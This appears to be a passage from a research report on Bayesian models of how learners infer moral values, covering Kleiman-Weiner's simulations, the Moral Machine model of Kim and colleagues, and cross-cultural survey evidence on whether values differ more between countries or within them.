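Since $A$ and $B$ come from the same exponential distribution, the ratio on the right is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner can therefore infer from each choice whether $r$ is above or below a random number. An agent with an $r$ of 0.3 accepts 30% of the offers. After ten offers involving the same kind of recipient, the learner can place her $r$ in an interval about 0.18 wide on average, and after 25 offers, about 0.08 wide.

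The simulated agents are so consistent that it is fair to ignore noise here. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5, so an agent picks the better option 99.3% of the time even when it is better by only one unit of utility. Real people facing stakes that average 10 units are probably more erratic, and a learner would need more choices to estimate their weights.

The learner mostly observes its kin and its own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show its estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. It soon recovers the weights of its kin and in-group but still has "significant uncertainty" about the ten agents in the other group. It also identifies the cooperative community quickly. Reciprocal ties between pairs are rare, so it finds them more slowly and makes more mistakes about them.

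These results are qualitative, since the paper shows true and estimated weights as shaded grids without reporting numerical errors. The method also returns only the most probable set of weights, not a range. Kleiman-Weiner's (2018) thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, presents the same simulation in a chapter, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The learner's success with its own group is only weak evidence about the quality of the prior. Suppose nine-tenths of 1,000 observations concern that group. Each member then has about 90 recorded choices on average, and each outsider about 10. With 90 choices per person, almost any reasonable prior would lead to similar estimates, just as the woman's three estimates nearly agreed after ten readings. The prior matters most for the outsiders, because they have fewer recorded choices, and the learner's estimates are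 worst for them.

Testing whether group norms help with outsiders would require running the same learner with a different prior, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not do. Their appendix gives one set of assumptions for all the simulations. They also note in their discussion that the two groups "shared similar values", which makes this society a poor test of the benefits of separate norms.

In the town example, the within-group variance is 0.03 and the learner knows ten members of her own group well. If both groups have the same norm, using her own group's average to predict the next outsider gives an expected squared error of 0.033, and a separate norm for outsiders does better only once she knows more than ten of them. If the norms instead differ across groups with a variance of 0.01, her own group's average gives an error of 0.053, and a separate norm does better once she knows two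 outsiders. A learner with a single norm would therefore probably have predicted the simulated out-group better than the learner in the paper, but only because the groups happened to be alike.

The in-group weight applies to members of a person's own group, so two people with the same weight favour different people if they belong to different groups. If the learner assumes a single norm and her neighbours give their in-group a high weight, she should expect outsiders to favour their own group just as strongly, not to favour hers.

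Outsiders' choices can also be ambiguous. An outsider who helps a few members of the learner's group may care about everyone, or he may strongly favour his own group but have a few friends in the learner's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out this ambiguity. Under their prior, reciprocal ties are rare, so a learner that has observed few of his choices will lean towards the first explanation. If the second is correct, the learner will overestimate his impartiality.

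### Correlations that come from adding up to one

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the identity matrix as the within-group covariance for both groups. That leaves the weights uncorrelated until the rescaling makes them add up to one. A sum that is always one cannot vary with anything, so for the first of the six weights

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{6} \mathrm{Cov}(w_1, w_k) = 0$$

The variance is positive, so the covariances must sum to a negative number. If all six weights have the same variance and all pairs have the same covariance, the correlation between any two weights is exactly $-1/5$. The model therefore assumes a trade-off between the weights that nobody has observed.

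With unequal weights, the correlation between a particular pair depends on the norm and the method of rescaling, and it can be far from $-1/5$. If the kin and in-group weights in a group always added up to 80% of the total, their correlation would be $-1$. Yet Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that in some societies people who give kin a high weight may also give the in-group one. To learn this from the data, a model has to estimate covariances between the weights, which Kim and colleagues added a year later.

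### Whose values the learner adopts

The simulated learner does not stop at estimating other people's weights. It also uses them to set its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that it wants its weights to be close to those of the people it values, and so minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how much the learner values person $i$, $w_i^p$ is its estimate of that person's weight on principle $p$, and $w_L^p$ is its own weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives an average of everyone's weights in proportion to how much the learner values them:

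$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i^p}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Suppose a child values her caregiver at 1.2 and nine other members of her group at 0.2 each. The caregiver's weight on kin is 0.50, and the others average 0.30. The child averages these weights in proportion to how much she values each person, which gives her a weight of 0.38. If she were more attached to the caregiver, she would end up closer to 0.50. The new weights may make her value other people more, so she repeats the calculation until nothing changes. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment took over their caregiver's values, and learners with a weak attachment ended up near their group's average.

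Mistakes about outsiders' values do little harm at this stage if the learner cares little about outsiders. If the example also includes ten outsiders, each valued at 0.02, whose average kin weight is 0.10, the child settles on 0.36. If she wrongly believes that their average is 0.30, she settles on 0.375. Because even this large error barely changes her own values, nothing in her moral development leads her to correct it.

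Learners also revise their weights to fit their feelings about particular people, which can shift a group's norm over time. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the agents in each generation formed an attachment to another agent chosen at random, and impartial weights predominated after three generations. The same change took about ten generations when agents tended to form attachments to those they met most often. If real norms can change this fast, what an observer learns about a group from one generation may not apply two generations later.

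### Eight answers to predict five

Kim and colleagues applied the model to human choices from the Moral Machine, which by October 2017 had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people in over 180 countries. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by a list of 24 counts, covering the characters and circumstances such as crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones then converts the list into 18 abstract features. For example, two old men and one old woman add three to the feature "old".

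The features describe the people at risk but not their relation to the respondent, such as whether one is a brother or compatriot. The study therefore tests the statistical structure of the 2017 model but not its six principles, and it provides no evidence about how much people favor their own kin or group.

Each respondent's 18 weights vary around a group norm, with a full covariance matrix. For this matrix, Kim and colleagues use the LKJ (Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe) prior, a standard distribution over correlation matrices. Its density is proportional to the correlation matrix's determinant raised to the power $\eta - 1$. At $\eta = 1$ all correlation matrices are equally likely, and higher values favour weaker correlations. Kim and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2.

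This preference is stronger than it sounds because its strength also depends on the number of features. With 18 features, the prior gives each correlation a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The correlation of 0.8 between kin and in-group in the earlier example would be more than three and a half standard deviations from the mean, so a learner with this prior would need a lot of evidence to infer it. The prior protects the learner from false patterns but slows learning when strong links between values are real.

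As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 respondents from Denmark. This produced a Danish norm, a matrix of correlations, and a set of weights for each person. The weights differed among the three Danes they singled out. The model estimates 1,782 individual weights and 153 correlations from 1,287 answers, so the estimates depend a good deal on the prior. The Danish correlations may be right, but Kim and colleagues did not check them against other answers or compare them with another country's.

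The group norm has a prior as well. It is centred on zero, where a feature makes no difference to the choice, and it has the same covariance as the weights within the group. In the notation of the layered prior, $M$ is fixed at zero and $T$ equals $\Sigma_g$. If the members' weights were known exactly, the share of the norm that comes from their average would be

$$\frac{T}{T+\Sigma_g/n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

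or 80% with four people and 99% with 128. For a single large group, then, the assumption makes little difference. It would matter to someone who used the same model on a new country, because one well-known member would count for half of the prediction about the next, instead of the quarter in the woman's example. Kim and colleagues did not estimate how uniform countries are.

For the main test, the researchers randomly chose 10,000 people from all Moral Machine users who had finished at least one session, and kept each person's first 13 answers. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. They compared the model with three simpler benchmark models.

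| Model | What it puts weights on | Do people differ? | Does it learn from other people? | Can weights be correlated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | No | Yes | No |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | No | Yes | No |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | Yes | No | No |
| Full model | 18 abstract features | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and describe them in words. The full model and benchmarks 1 and 2 improve as the sample grows, but benchmark 3 does not, as expected with a fixed common prior. They attribute the accuracy gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 to abstraction, the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to individual differences, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model to the group hierarchy.

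The left end of these curves is less certain because four respondents provide only 20 answers to predict. If the true accuracy were 75%, the accuracy measured on a single sample of that size would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for 128 respondents and 640 answers.

### A gain from pooling

The Moral Machine test supports pooling data across people. Visitors to the site from different parts of the world have enough in common that one person's answers help predict another's. A learner that uses these similarities and also lets people differ does better than one that learns from each person's answers alone.

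The prediction test is not evidence that countries have their own moral norms. Kim and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that they draw on a model that integrates observations from people in different groups, but in this test they treated each sample as one group, whatever countries its members came from. In this report's terms, the full model in that test has a single learned norm. A person's country doesn't affect the prediction, so the result would look much the same whether countries differ a lot or not at all.

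The full model's margin over benchmark 3 could come partly from things other than the learned norm, because the model also learns how widely people vary on each feature and which weights go together. The comparison with benchmark 2 has the same problem, since that benchmark lacks both individual differences and correlations. A comparison with a model that has individual weights and a learned norm but no correlations would show whether the correlations add anything, but it is missing.

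Benchmark 3 is also easy to beat, because it has to estimate 18 weights from eight yes-or-no answers and its prior is centred on zero. If a respondent's first eight dilemmas give no information about a feature, the benchmark assigns a 50% chance to each side of a dilemma whose sides differ only in that feature. Suppose the average weight on the feature is 1.4, enough for a typical person to choose one side 80% of the time. Any model that has learned the average will do better, but so will a fixed common prior centred on 1.4, which learns nothing from the other respondents. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of a well-centred prior, but not that a learner has to find the centre through pooling. A fixed prior based on reliable averages from earlier data might do just as well.

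When people from many countries are pooled, the learned correlations may come entirely from differences between the countries, as with the town and the valley. A test with one group cannot detect this.

Finally, the model predicts each person's answers to five new dilemmas after receiving eight of that person's other answers. Its accuracy could be a good deal lower for someone with no recorded answers. Kim and colleagues also train and test on the same kind of dilemma, and they suggest that researchers try the learned weights in other settings.

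### Response times and a second dataset

Kim and colleagues also examined how long people took to answer. They fitted the model to 22,451 answers by 1,727 people in the United States, leaving out answers that took more than two minutes. They measured the certainty of each prediction by how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. People answered faster when the prediction was more certain, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents how people resolve such dilemmas.

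The pattern fits the idea that people weigh one outcome against another and slow down when the two are close. It does not favour any of the priors, since every model that can tell easy dilemmas from hard ones predicts it, and Kim and colleagues do not report the same analysis for the benchmarks. Reaction times may be more useful as extra data about a person. An answer shows which outcome someone prefers, and a quick answer suggests that they prefer it by a wide margin. That could help a great deal with a new person who has made only two or three choices. Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues note that the usual choice models leave out reaction times and changes of mind, and point to sequential-sampling models from cognitive science, which cover accuracy, reaction time and uncertainty together.

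Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, proposes two Bayesian models and uses Moral Machine data to study three mechanisms that may help a learner infer values quickly: abstraction, the dynamics between society and individual, and response times. The first two correspond to the abstract features and group hierarchy to which Kim and colleagues attribute the gains in their paper. The thesis and the paper both use data from the Moral Machine website, so they are not independent tests.

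Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted Kim and colleagues' model to data from a German experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues. She chose not to use Moral Machine data because she doubted that everyone takes a game-like website seriously, and because visitors may not know that researchers use their answers. In the German experiment, people drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose which of two lanes to steer into when both had obstacles. The obstacles were male figures who varied in age and number. Of the 216 participants, 201 finished, and each participant faced 24 test dilemmas.

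Sivill's version of the model had an accuracy of 82%, which shows that the approach works outside the Moral Machine. This figure is not comparable with accuracies on Kim and colleagues' data, because her experiment had more choices per weight. Her model has six features and each person made 24 choices, or four for each weight. A Moral Machine respondent with eight training answers gives less than half an answer per weight.

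Sivill's worry about data quality matters even more for a comparison between countries. Suppose people everywhere would spare the younger person 80% of the time if they paid attention. The recorded share would be 77% in a country where 10% of answers are random clicks, and 71% in a country where 30% are. A learner with country norms would wrongly infer that people in the second country care less about sparing the young, when they only paid less attention.

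Sivill also questions the use of normal distributions, asking whether people's weights cluster around the group norm with few people far from it. The answer matters most for unusual individuals. If the norm is 0 and one reading with a noise variance of 1 comes out at 6, a normal prior with variance 1 moves the estimate halfway back to the norm, to 3. A Cauchy prior with scale 1, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, gives a most probable value of about 5.7. For a reading of 1, the two priors give 0.5 and about 0.36. With heavy tails, the learner moves its estimates for ordinary people towards the norm but changes those for extreme people relatively little. An outsider from a group with a very different norm looks extreme to a learner that knows only its own group, so heavy tails offer some protection when the learner has applied the wrong norm.

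She also reports that accuracy improved when she built statements from deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, into the prior. If this holds more widely, a learner could start with a prior centred on a better value than zero without first observing many people.

### Separating country norms from correlations

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sivill compared several groups in a prediction test, and no one seems to have published a refit of the Moral Machine answers that compares country norms with a single human norm. *The Moral Machine experiment* provides public data for such a refit. It reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and finds three major clusters of countries.

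A suitable experiment would fit six models to the same answers. The models would use three kinds of norm: a single learned norm, a separate norm for each country, or a layered prior. Each kind would be fitted with and without correlations between weights. All six models would use the same 18 features and let individuals differ. Comparing models that differ only in their norm would show what country norms add, and comparing models that differ only in whether they include correlations would show what correlations add.

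Sixty countries with 200 respondents each would provide 156,000 answers, about 0.4% of the total. The researchers should set aside ten of those countries and some of the people in the other fifty, then train on the rest. Country norms should help most with new people from the fifty known countries who haven't answered anything yet. In the ten unseen countries, as with the woman's travellers, the layered prior should have an advantage over the single norm only after the first person from each country.

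Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing a human norm with a country norm. Suppose 80% of people worldwide would spare the younger person but only 65% would in one country. A model with the human norm and a model with the right country norm both predict that a stranger from that country will spare the younger person, and both are right 65% of the time. They differ only in the probability they give to that prediction. A common way to score probabilities is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual answer, and lower scores are better. The country norm scores 0.647 and the human norm 0.708. Giving each answer a probability of 50% would score 0.693, so the human norm does worse than that here, although it is as accurate as the country norm.

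The researchers should test the correlations by scoring predictions about features that a person's training answers did not involve. For those features, a model without correlations can only predict the norm.

The researchers could check whether the gains from country norms are real by shuffling the country labels among respondents and fitting the models again. A model with shuffled labels has just as many norms to adjust, but its labels no longer identify respondents' countries. If it predicts as well as the original, the apparent benefit of country norms came from the extra flexibility rather than the countries.

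The hardest part would be finding out whether the correlations themselves differ between countries. A full covariance matrix has 171 separate numbers, and 200 people would provide only 2,600 answers from which to estimate them, so it would make sense to try this with the few countries that have tens of thousands of respondents. The researchers could estimate the correlations in one of these countries, use them to predict answers in another, and count how often people give answers to which the model assigned a low probability. If that happens much more often than in the first country, real observers are likely to make the woman's mistake with the valley man too.

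## How much moral values differ between and within groups

Kim and colleagues' prediction test mixed people from many countries, so it could not show whether national norms would have helped. Surveys that ask many people in many countries the same question provide better evidence. Researchers can divide the variance of the answers into variance between countries, $T$, and variance among people within a country, $\sigma^2$. The share between countries is $T/(T+\sigma^2)$. In the example of the woman and the travellers, this share was 25%, so getting to know one traveller well should move her expectation of the next 25% of the way toward the first.

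### Altruism and reciprocity in 76 countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) measured several social preferences in representative samples from 76 countries. To measure altruism, interviewers asked more than 78,000 people how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. For positive reciprocity, people rated their willingness to return a favour and chose a present for a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. For negative reciprocity, they rated their willingness to take revenge and to punish unfair behaviour. The researchers chose these questions because the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

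Differences between countries accounted for 12.3% of the variance in altruism, 12.0% in positive reciprocity and 7.0% in negative reciprocity. Roughly nine-tenths of the variation was among people in the same country. Yet 80% of the 2,850 possible pairs of countries differed significantly in altruism at the 1% level.

These two results are consistent. If altruism is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among individuals worldwide, a between-country share of 12.3% means that national averages have a standard deviation of 0.35, and two random countries typically differ by about 0.5. With 1,000 respondents in each country, a gap of only 0.11 is significant at the 1% level. About 83% of pairs should have a gap at least that big, close to the 80% that the researchers found.

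People from different countries still overlap a great deal. A gap of one standard deviation between two countries' average altruism is wide by these standards. Even then, a random person from the less altruistic country will be more altruistic than a random person from the other over a fifth of the time.

Some of the variation within countries is noise. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which looks like differences between individuals but mostly cancels out in a national average. Falk and colleagues note that repeated answers to single questions of this kind usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Dividing the between-country shares by those figures to correct for noise gives 21% to 25% for altruism, 20% to 24% for positive reciprocity and 12% to 14% for negative reciprocity. The woman's illustrative numbers, 12.5% with noise and 25% without it, are close to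 those for altruism.

An observer could also group people by region or sex. In a regression, country, age, sex and self-rated skill at maths together explained 13% of the variance in altruism and 13% in positive reciprocity. Replacing countries with regions inside them raised these figures to 19% and 22%. Part of the increase is automatic because there are many more regions than countries, but a region may well have its own norm. Grouping by sex is nearly useless here. Women scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than men on altruism, a difference that explains 0.25% of the variance if the two groups are equally large.

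### Religion, sexuality and the family

Other values differ more between countries. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculated how much of the variation in answers to 243 questions was between countries. The data came from 87,882 respondents in 59 countries in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of national samples. The average between-country share was 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for both corruption and migration, and 9% for science and technology. How important people considered their family hardly varied by country. The variation between countries did not exceed the variation within them in any domain.

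Grouping people by town, region or cultural zone instead of country barely changed the pattern. The choice of countries mattered more. Adding European data, which gave Western countries more weight, produced shares that correlated at only 0.60 with the original ones. A value can therefore look fairly universal in one set of countries and much less so in another.

The between-country share for family is a ratio, so its low value could reflect large differences between individuals or small differences between countries. If almost everyone says that family is very important, the variances within and between countries are both small, and an observer can confidently predict any stranger's answer. But the observer would still know little about how that stranger trades family off against other values. Two people who both call family very important may disagree about whether to hire a brother over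 a better candidate, and a moral weight on kin is meant to capture that disagreement.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, also found more consensus than disagreement between countries. They used three datasets with different measures of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Conformity was the only value whose pattern suggested a meaning shared within cultures, which makes it a good candidate for a group norm.

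People in different countries rank values in much the same order. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall ranking.

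A correlation of 0.80 still allows considerable national differences. If each country's rating of a value is the human average plus an independent national deviation, the correlation will be about 0.80 when those deviations are three-quarters as large as the differences between the values' average ratings. A learner can therefore centre its prior on the shared ranking, but it also needs an estimate of how far national norms scatter around that centre. Centring the prior on zero for every value, as Kim and colleagues' model does, seems to waste the shared information for values of this kind.

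### Same order, different strengths

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of classic moral dilemmas, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. It reports the same qualitative pattern of preferences in every country, but substantial differences in how strong those preferences were.

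Two groups can agree on which of two actions is more acceptable but differ in how many people approve of each. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, about four-fifths of people in earlier samples approved of pulling a lever to divert the trolley, but only about half approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. If 90% of people in one country approved of the lever and 65% of the push, and the figures in another country were 60% and 30%, the lever would have more support in both countries, but the countries would differ by 30 points on the lever and 35 on the push.

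For two groups of equal size, in which proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ say yes and $\bar p$ is their average, the between-group share is

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

In the imaginary countries, nationality explains 12% of the variance on either question. One researcher could truthfully report that figure, another a 30-point gap between the countries, and a third a universal pattern.

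Group differences that explain a small share of the variance can still be useful for predicting a yes-or-no answer. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another say yes, the difference between countries explains only 4% of the variance. But an observer who knows each country's percentage can predict a stranger's answer correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an observer who knows only the overall average.

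Awad and colleagues also report a strong association between the dilemma answers and relational mobility, which is how freely people in a society can choose and change their relationships. If the association holds, relational mobility could help an observer guess the norm of a country she has never observed, just as soil uranium helped Gelman make estimates for unmeasured counties.

The three clusters of countries in *The Moral Machine experiment* are harder to translate into a prior. A clustering method groups similar countries, and it will return clusters even when countries differ little compared with the people within them. A learner may be able to use the clusters to decide which countries to pool, but not to decide how much to trust the resulting norm.

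### Cultural distance

A single value of $T$ treats every pair of countries as equally likely to differ. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) proposed an index that gives each pair its own distance. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that they adapted it from the fixation index in population genetics, which measures how far gene frequencies in separate populations depart from what random mating across all of them would produce. The cultural version applies the same measure to survey answers, with social learning in place of mating, and accounts for variation within each group. Researchers have also applied it to groups much smaller than nations, such as four pastoralist ethnic groups in Kenya.

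*Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students on an American business course, used distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues had calculated from 170,247 respondents in 85 nations. The distances between the students' home countries and the United States ranged from 0.025 to 0.192. For a single yes-or-no question with an average of 50%, the formula above gives 0.025 when 42% of one country and 58% of the other say yes, and 0.192 when 28% and 72% do. These splits are only equivalents, because the index combines many questions.

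Such distances could improve on the layered prior for an observer who knows one country well. She could rely more on her own norm for people from similar cultures and less for people from distant ones, rather than expecting every foreign norm to differ from her own by the same amount. The drawback is that one number covers values, beliefs and norms of all sorts, even though two countries might be far apart on religion and close on altruism.

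In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained models to predict people's countries from their answers to the World Values Survey. The resulting distances from the United States and China replicated earlier ones, and the method also identified the questions on which two countries differed most.

Classifiers of this kind can work well even when no single question separates the countries. Suppose two countries differ by half a within-country standard deviation on each of 40 questions, and the answers are otherwise independent. A classifier would identify a person's country correctly 60% of the time from one answer and 94% of the time from all 40. Real answers are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a classifier could identify the anonymous letter writer's group much more reliably from her views on many subjects than from her one choice about kin.

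### Offers in a bargaining game

How much groups differ in a bargaining experiment depends heavily on which groups the researchers compare. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Previous studies had found average offers of 40% to 50% in cities around the world. Among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was 26%.

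| Group | Pairs | Average offer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15 | 48% | 6.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 27 | 45% | 9.6 |
| Tucson | 24 | 44% | 7.2 |
| Yogyakarta, lower stakes | 94 | 44% | 17 |
| Jerusalem | 30 | 36% | 16 |
| Mapuche, Chile | 31 | 34% | 18 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 14 |

If each group counts equally, about 23% of the variance in offers lies between groups. The figure is about 4% for the three American groups alone, so someone who studied only American students would conclude that group norms hardly matter. For Los Angeles and the Machiguenga alone, it is about 50%.

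Henrich and Smith also found that wealth, household size, age and sex explained little of the variation. They think the results reflect differences in how the groups organise their economic life. Machiguenga families produce most of what they need and rarely cooperate beyond their kin. The samples are small, though, and an offer doesn't measure only a moral weight. People may offer half because they care about fairness or because they expect the other player to reject a lower offer.

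### Questions, scales and samples

Because the shares vary so much by topic, any overall figure for how much values differ depends on the mix of questions. Using the shares that Palikot and colleagues found, the average is 27% for eight questions about sexuality and two about science, but 13% for two about sexuality and eight about science. Palikot and colleagues add that cross-cultural researchers often choose variables they expect to differ, and that differences are easier to publish than similarities.

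Question wording can matter even within one topic. The World Values Survey has an altruism item that asks how similar respondents are to a person who finds it important to do something for the good of society. Across 35 countries, national averages on this item had a correlation of only 0.20 with Falk and colleagues' altruism measure, which was not statistically significant. A learner that uses a national norm from one altruism question to predict choices about something else may therefore predict them poorly.

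People also use rating scales differently. Some give high ratings to everything, and if this habit is more common in some countries, it creates false differences between them. Suppose two dozen countries have identical values, but differences in scale use give their national averages a standard deviation of 0.3, while individual ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 1. The measured between-country share of the variance will be about 8%, which is higher than the real survey's share for negative reciprocity. Habits that vary within a country lower the share instead.

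GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. The centred ratings show how much the person cares about each value compared with the others. Centring suits a model in which only relative weights matter, but it would hide a real difference if people in one country cared more about every value.

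Survey answers are also biased because people judge themselves against those around them. Someone who gives away a tenth of her income may call herself only moderately generous if her neighbours give a fifth. Such comparisons make national averages look more alike than they are. Asking for a definite amount, as Falk and colleagues did with the 1,000 euros, should reduce the problem. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for response style, and ruled out both as explanations for their results.

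Palikot and colleagues suggest that students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots, and the same could be true of people who volunteer to answer moral dilemmas on a website. If each country's volunteers fall halfway between their national norm and the human average, the measured variance between countries is a quarter of its true value. In the woman's example, the share of variance that lies between countries would drop from 25% to 8%. The volunteers may also differ less within each country, which would raise the share again.

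*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian solutions to trolley problems in a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so approval of sacrificing one person to save several is not limited to people who answer online questionnaires.

### National norms are moving apart

These shares also change over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured the spread of national averages on 40 World Values Survey items at each time point. The spread grew for 27 items. The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, a modest trend with many exceptions.

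Countries' values can grow further apart even when they all change in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis in which emancipative values, which favour personal freedom and equality, became more common in almost every nation, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If approval of some freedom rises from 30% to 40% in one country and from 35% to 60% in another, the gap grows from 5 points to 20. An observer who used the old gap would rely too much on her own country's norm when estimating approval in the other country.

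It is less clear whether knowing someone's country now helps more in predicting their values. Jackson and Medvedev measured how far apart country averages are, but the share of variation that lies between countries also depends on how much people within each country differ. If differences within countries have grown as fast as differences between them, that share has not changed.

### Which values call for a group norm

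The table shows what some of these shares imply for a learner who has one answer from each of several people in a new country. The right-hand column gives the number of people whose average should get the same weight as the average across all humans in predicting the next answer. The figures for altruism and reciprocity come from Falk and colleagues, and the others come from Palikot and colleagues.

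| Value | Share between countries | People needed to count for half |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 2 |
| Religion | 26% | 3 |
| Corruption, migration | 17% | 5 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 7 |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 7 |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 13 |

For sexuality and religion, the figures support using a layered prior with country norms. An observer can learn a lot about people in a country from even two or three acquaintances from there, and knowing the country's norm exactly would reduce her squared error by more than a quarter. Fischer and Schwartz's evidence suggests that this prior may also suit conformity.

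For altruism and positive reciprocity, the layered prior is still better, but using a single learned norm increases squared error by at most about an eighth when predicting a new person's answers. The increase is larger when the observer is estimating people's stable weights, because noise makes the raw between-country shares too low. For negative reciprocity and the stated importance of family, a single norm is good enough for most purposes. None of the surveys supports estimating each country separately from a handful of people. They also don't support giving everyone in a country the same weights, because most of the variation is within countries.

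### Some groups are more uniform than others

The simplest assumption about the within-group covariance is that it is the same everywhere.

Ultimatum game offers varied much more among the Mapuche than in Los Angeles, which contradicts the assumption that every group has the same spread. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points among the Mapuche and 6.5 in Los Angeles, so the variance was nearly eight times as large. Henrich and Smith infer that Americans agree more about the proper way to play. Someone who knew the Mapuche average but assumed the Los Angeles spread would expect 95% of Mapuche offers to fall between 21% and 47% of the stake. With the actual Mapuche spread, only about half would fall in that range if the offers followed a bell curve. The offers were scattered between 5% and 65%, with peaks at 15%, 33% and 50%, so a single average describes the group poorly. The exact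 variance ratio is uncertain because there were only 15 pairs in Los Angeles and 31 among the Mapuche, but a group-specific spread seems necessary for this game.

### From country averages to individual people

Two moral weights can be related one way between groups and the opposite way within them, as with basements and radon in Minnesota. Here are nine imaginary people from three countries, each listed with a weight on kin followed by a weight on the in-group.

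| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The country averages for kin and the in-group rise together, with a correlation of 1. Within each country, people who care more about kin care less about the in-group, and the correlation is $-1$. Across all nine people, the correlation is zero.

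In general, if $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the between-country shares of two values, the correlation across all individuals is

$$r = \sqrt{s_x s_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-s_x)(1-s_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

In the example, both shares are one half, so the two correlations cancel. If both shares were 12%, the correlation between countries would have a weight of 0.12 and the correlation within countries a weight of 0.88. A strong pattern in national averages may then be barely visible among individuals.

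Falk and colleagues' survey provides both correlations for the same questions.

| Pair | Between country averages | Among people within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and positive reciprocity | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Positive reciprocity and trust | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Altruism and trust | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Altruism and negative reciprocity | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Positive reciprocity and risk-taking | −0.26 | 0.07 |

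Countries where people take more risks have lower positive reciprocity on average, but within countries, people who take more risks are slightly more likely to return favours. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, and risk-taking is not a moral value. The correlation of $-0.13$ between altruism and negative reciprocity could be due to chance.

Noise explains part of the difference in the first row, because random error in the answers weakens correlations among individuals much more than correlations among national averages. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6, the correlation of 0.33 would be between 0.55 and 0.66 without the noise, not far below 0.71. But random error cannot reverse the sign of a correlation, so it doesn't explain the result on risk.

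In research on cultural values, most culture-level tests of the theory describe each culture by its average individual. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke argue that this is not accurate enough to capture which values are compatible within individuals, and propose using the distribution of people's values in each culture instead. The same caution applies to work on moral foundations, where researchers often place societies on a scale from concern for individuals to concern for group cohesion.

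### Whether values go together in the same way everywhere

The correlation between altruism and positive reciprocity was significant at the 1% level in all 76 countries. Results for other pairs were more mixed, and the number of countries with a significant correlation gives a rough idea of how much the correlations vary between countries.

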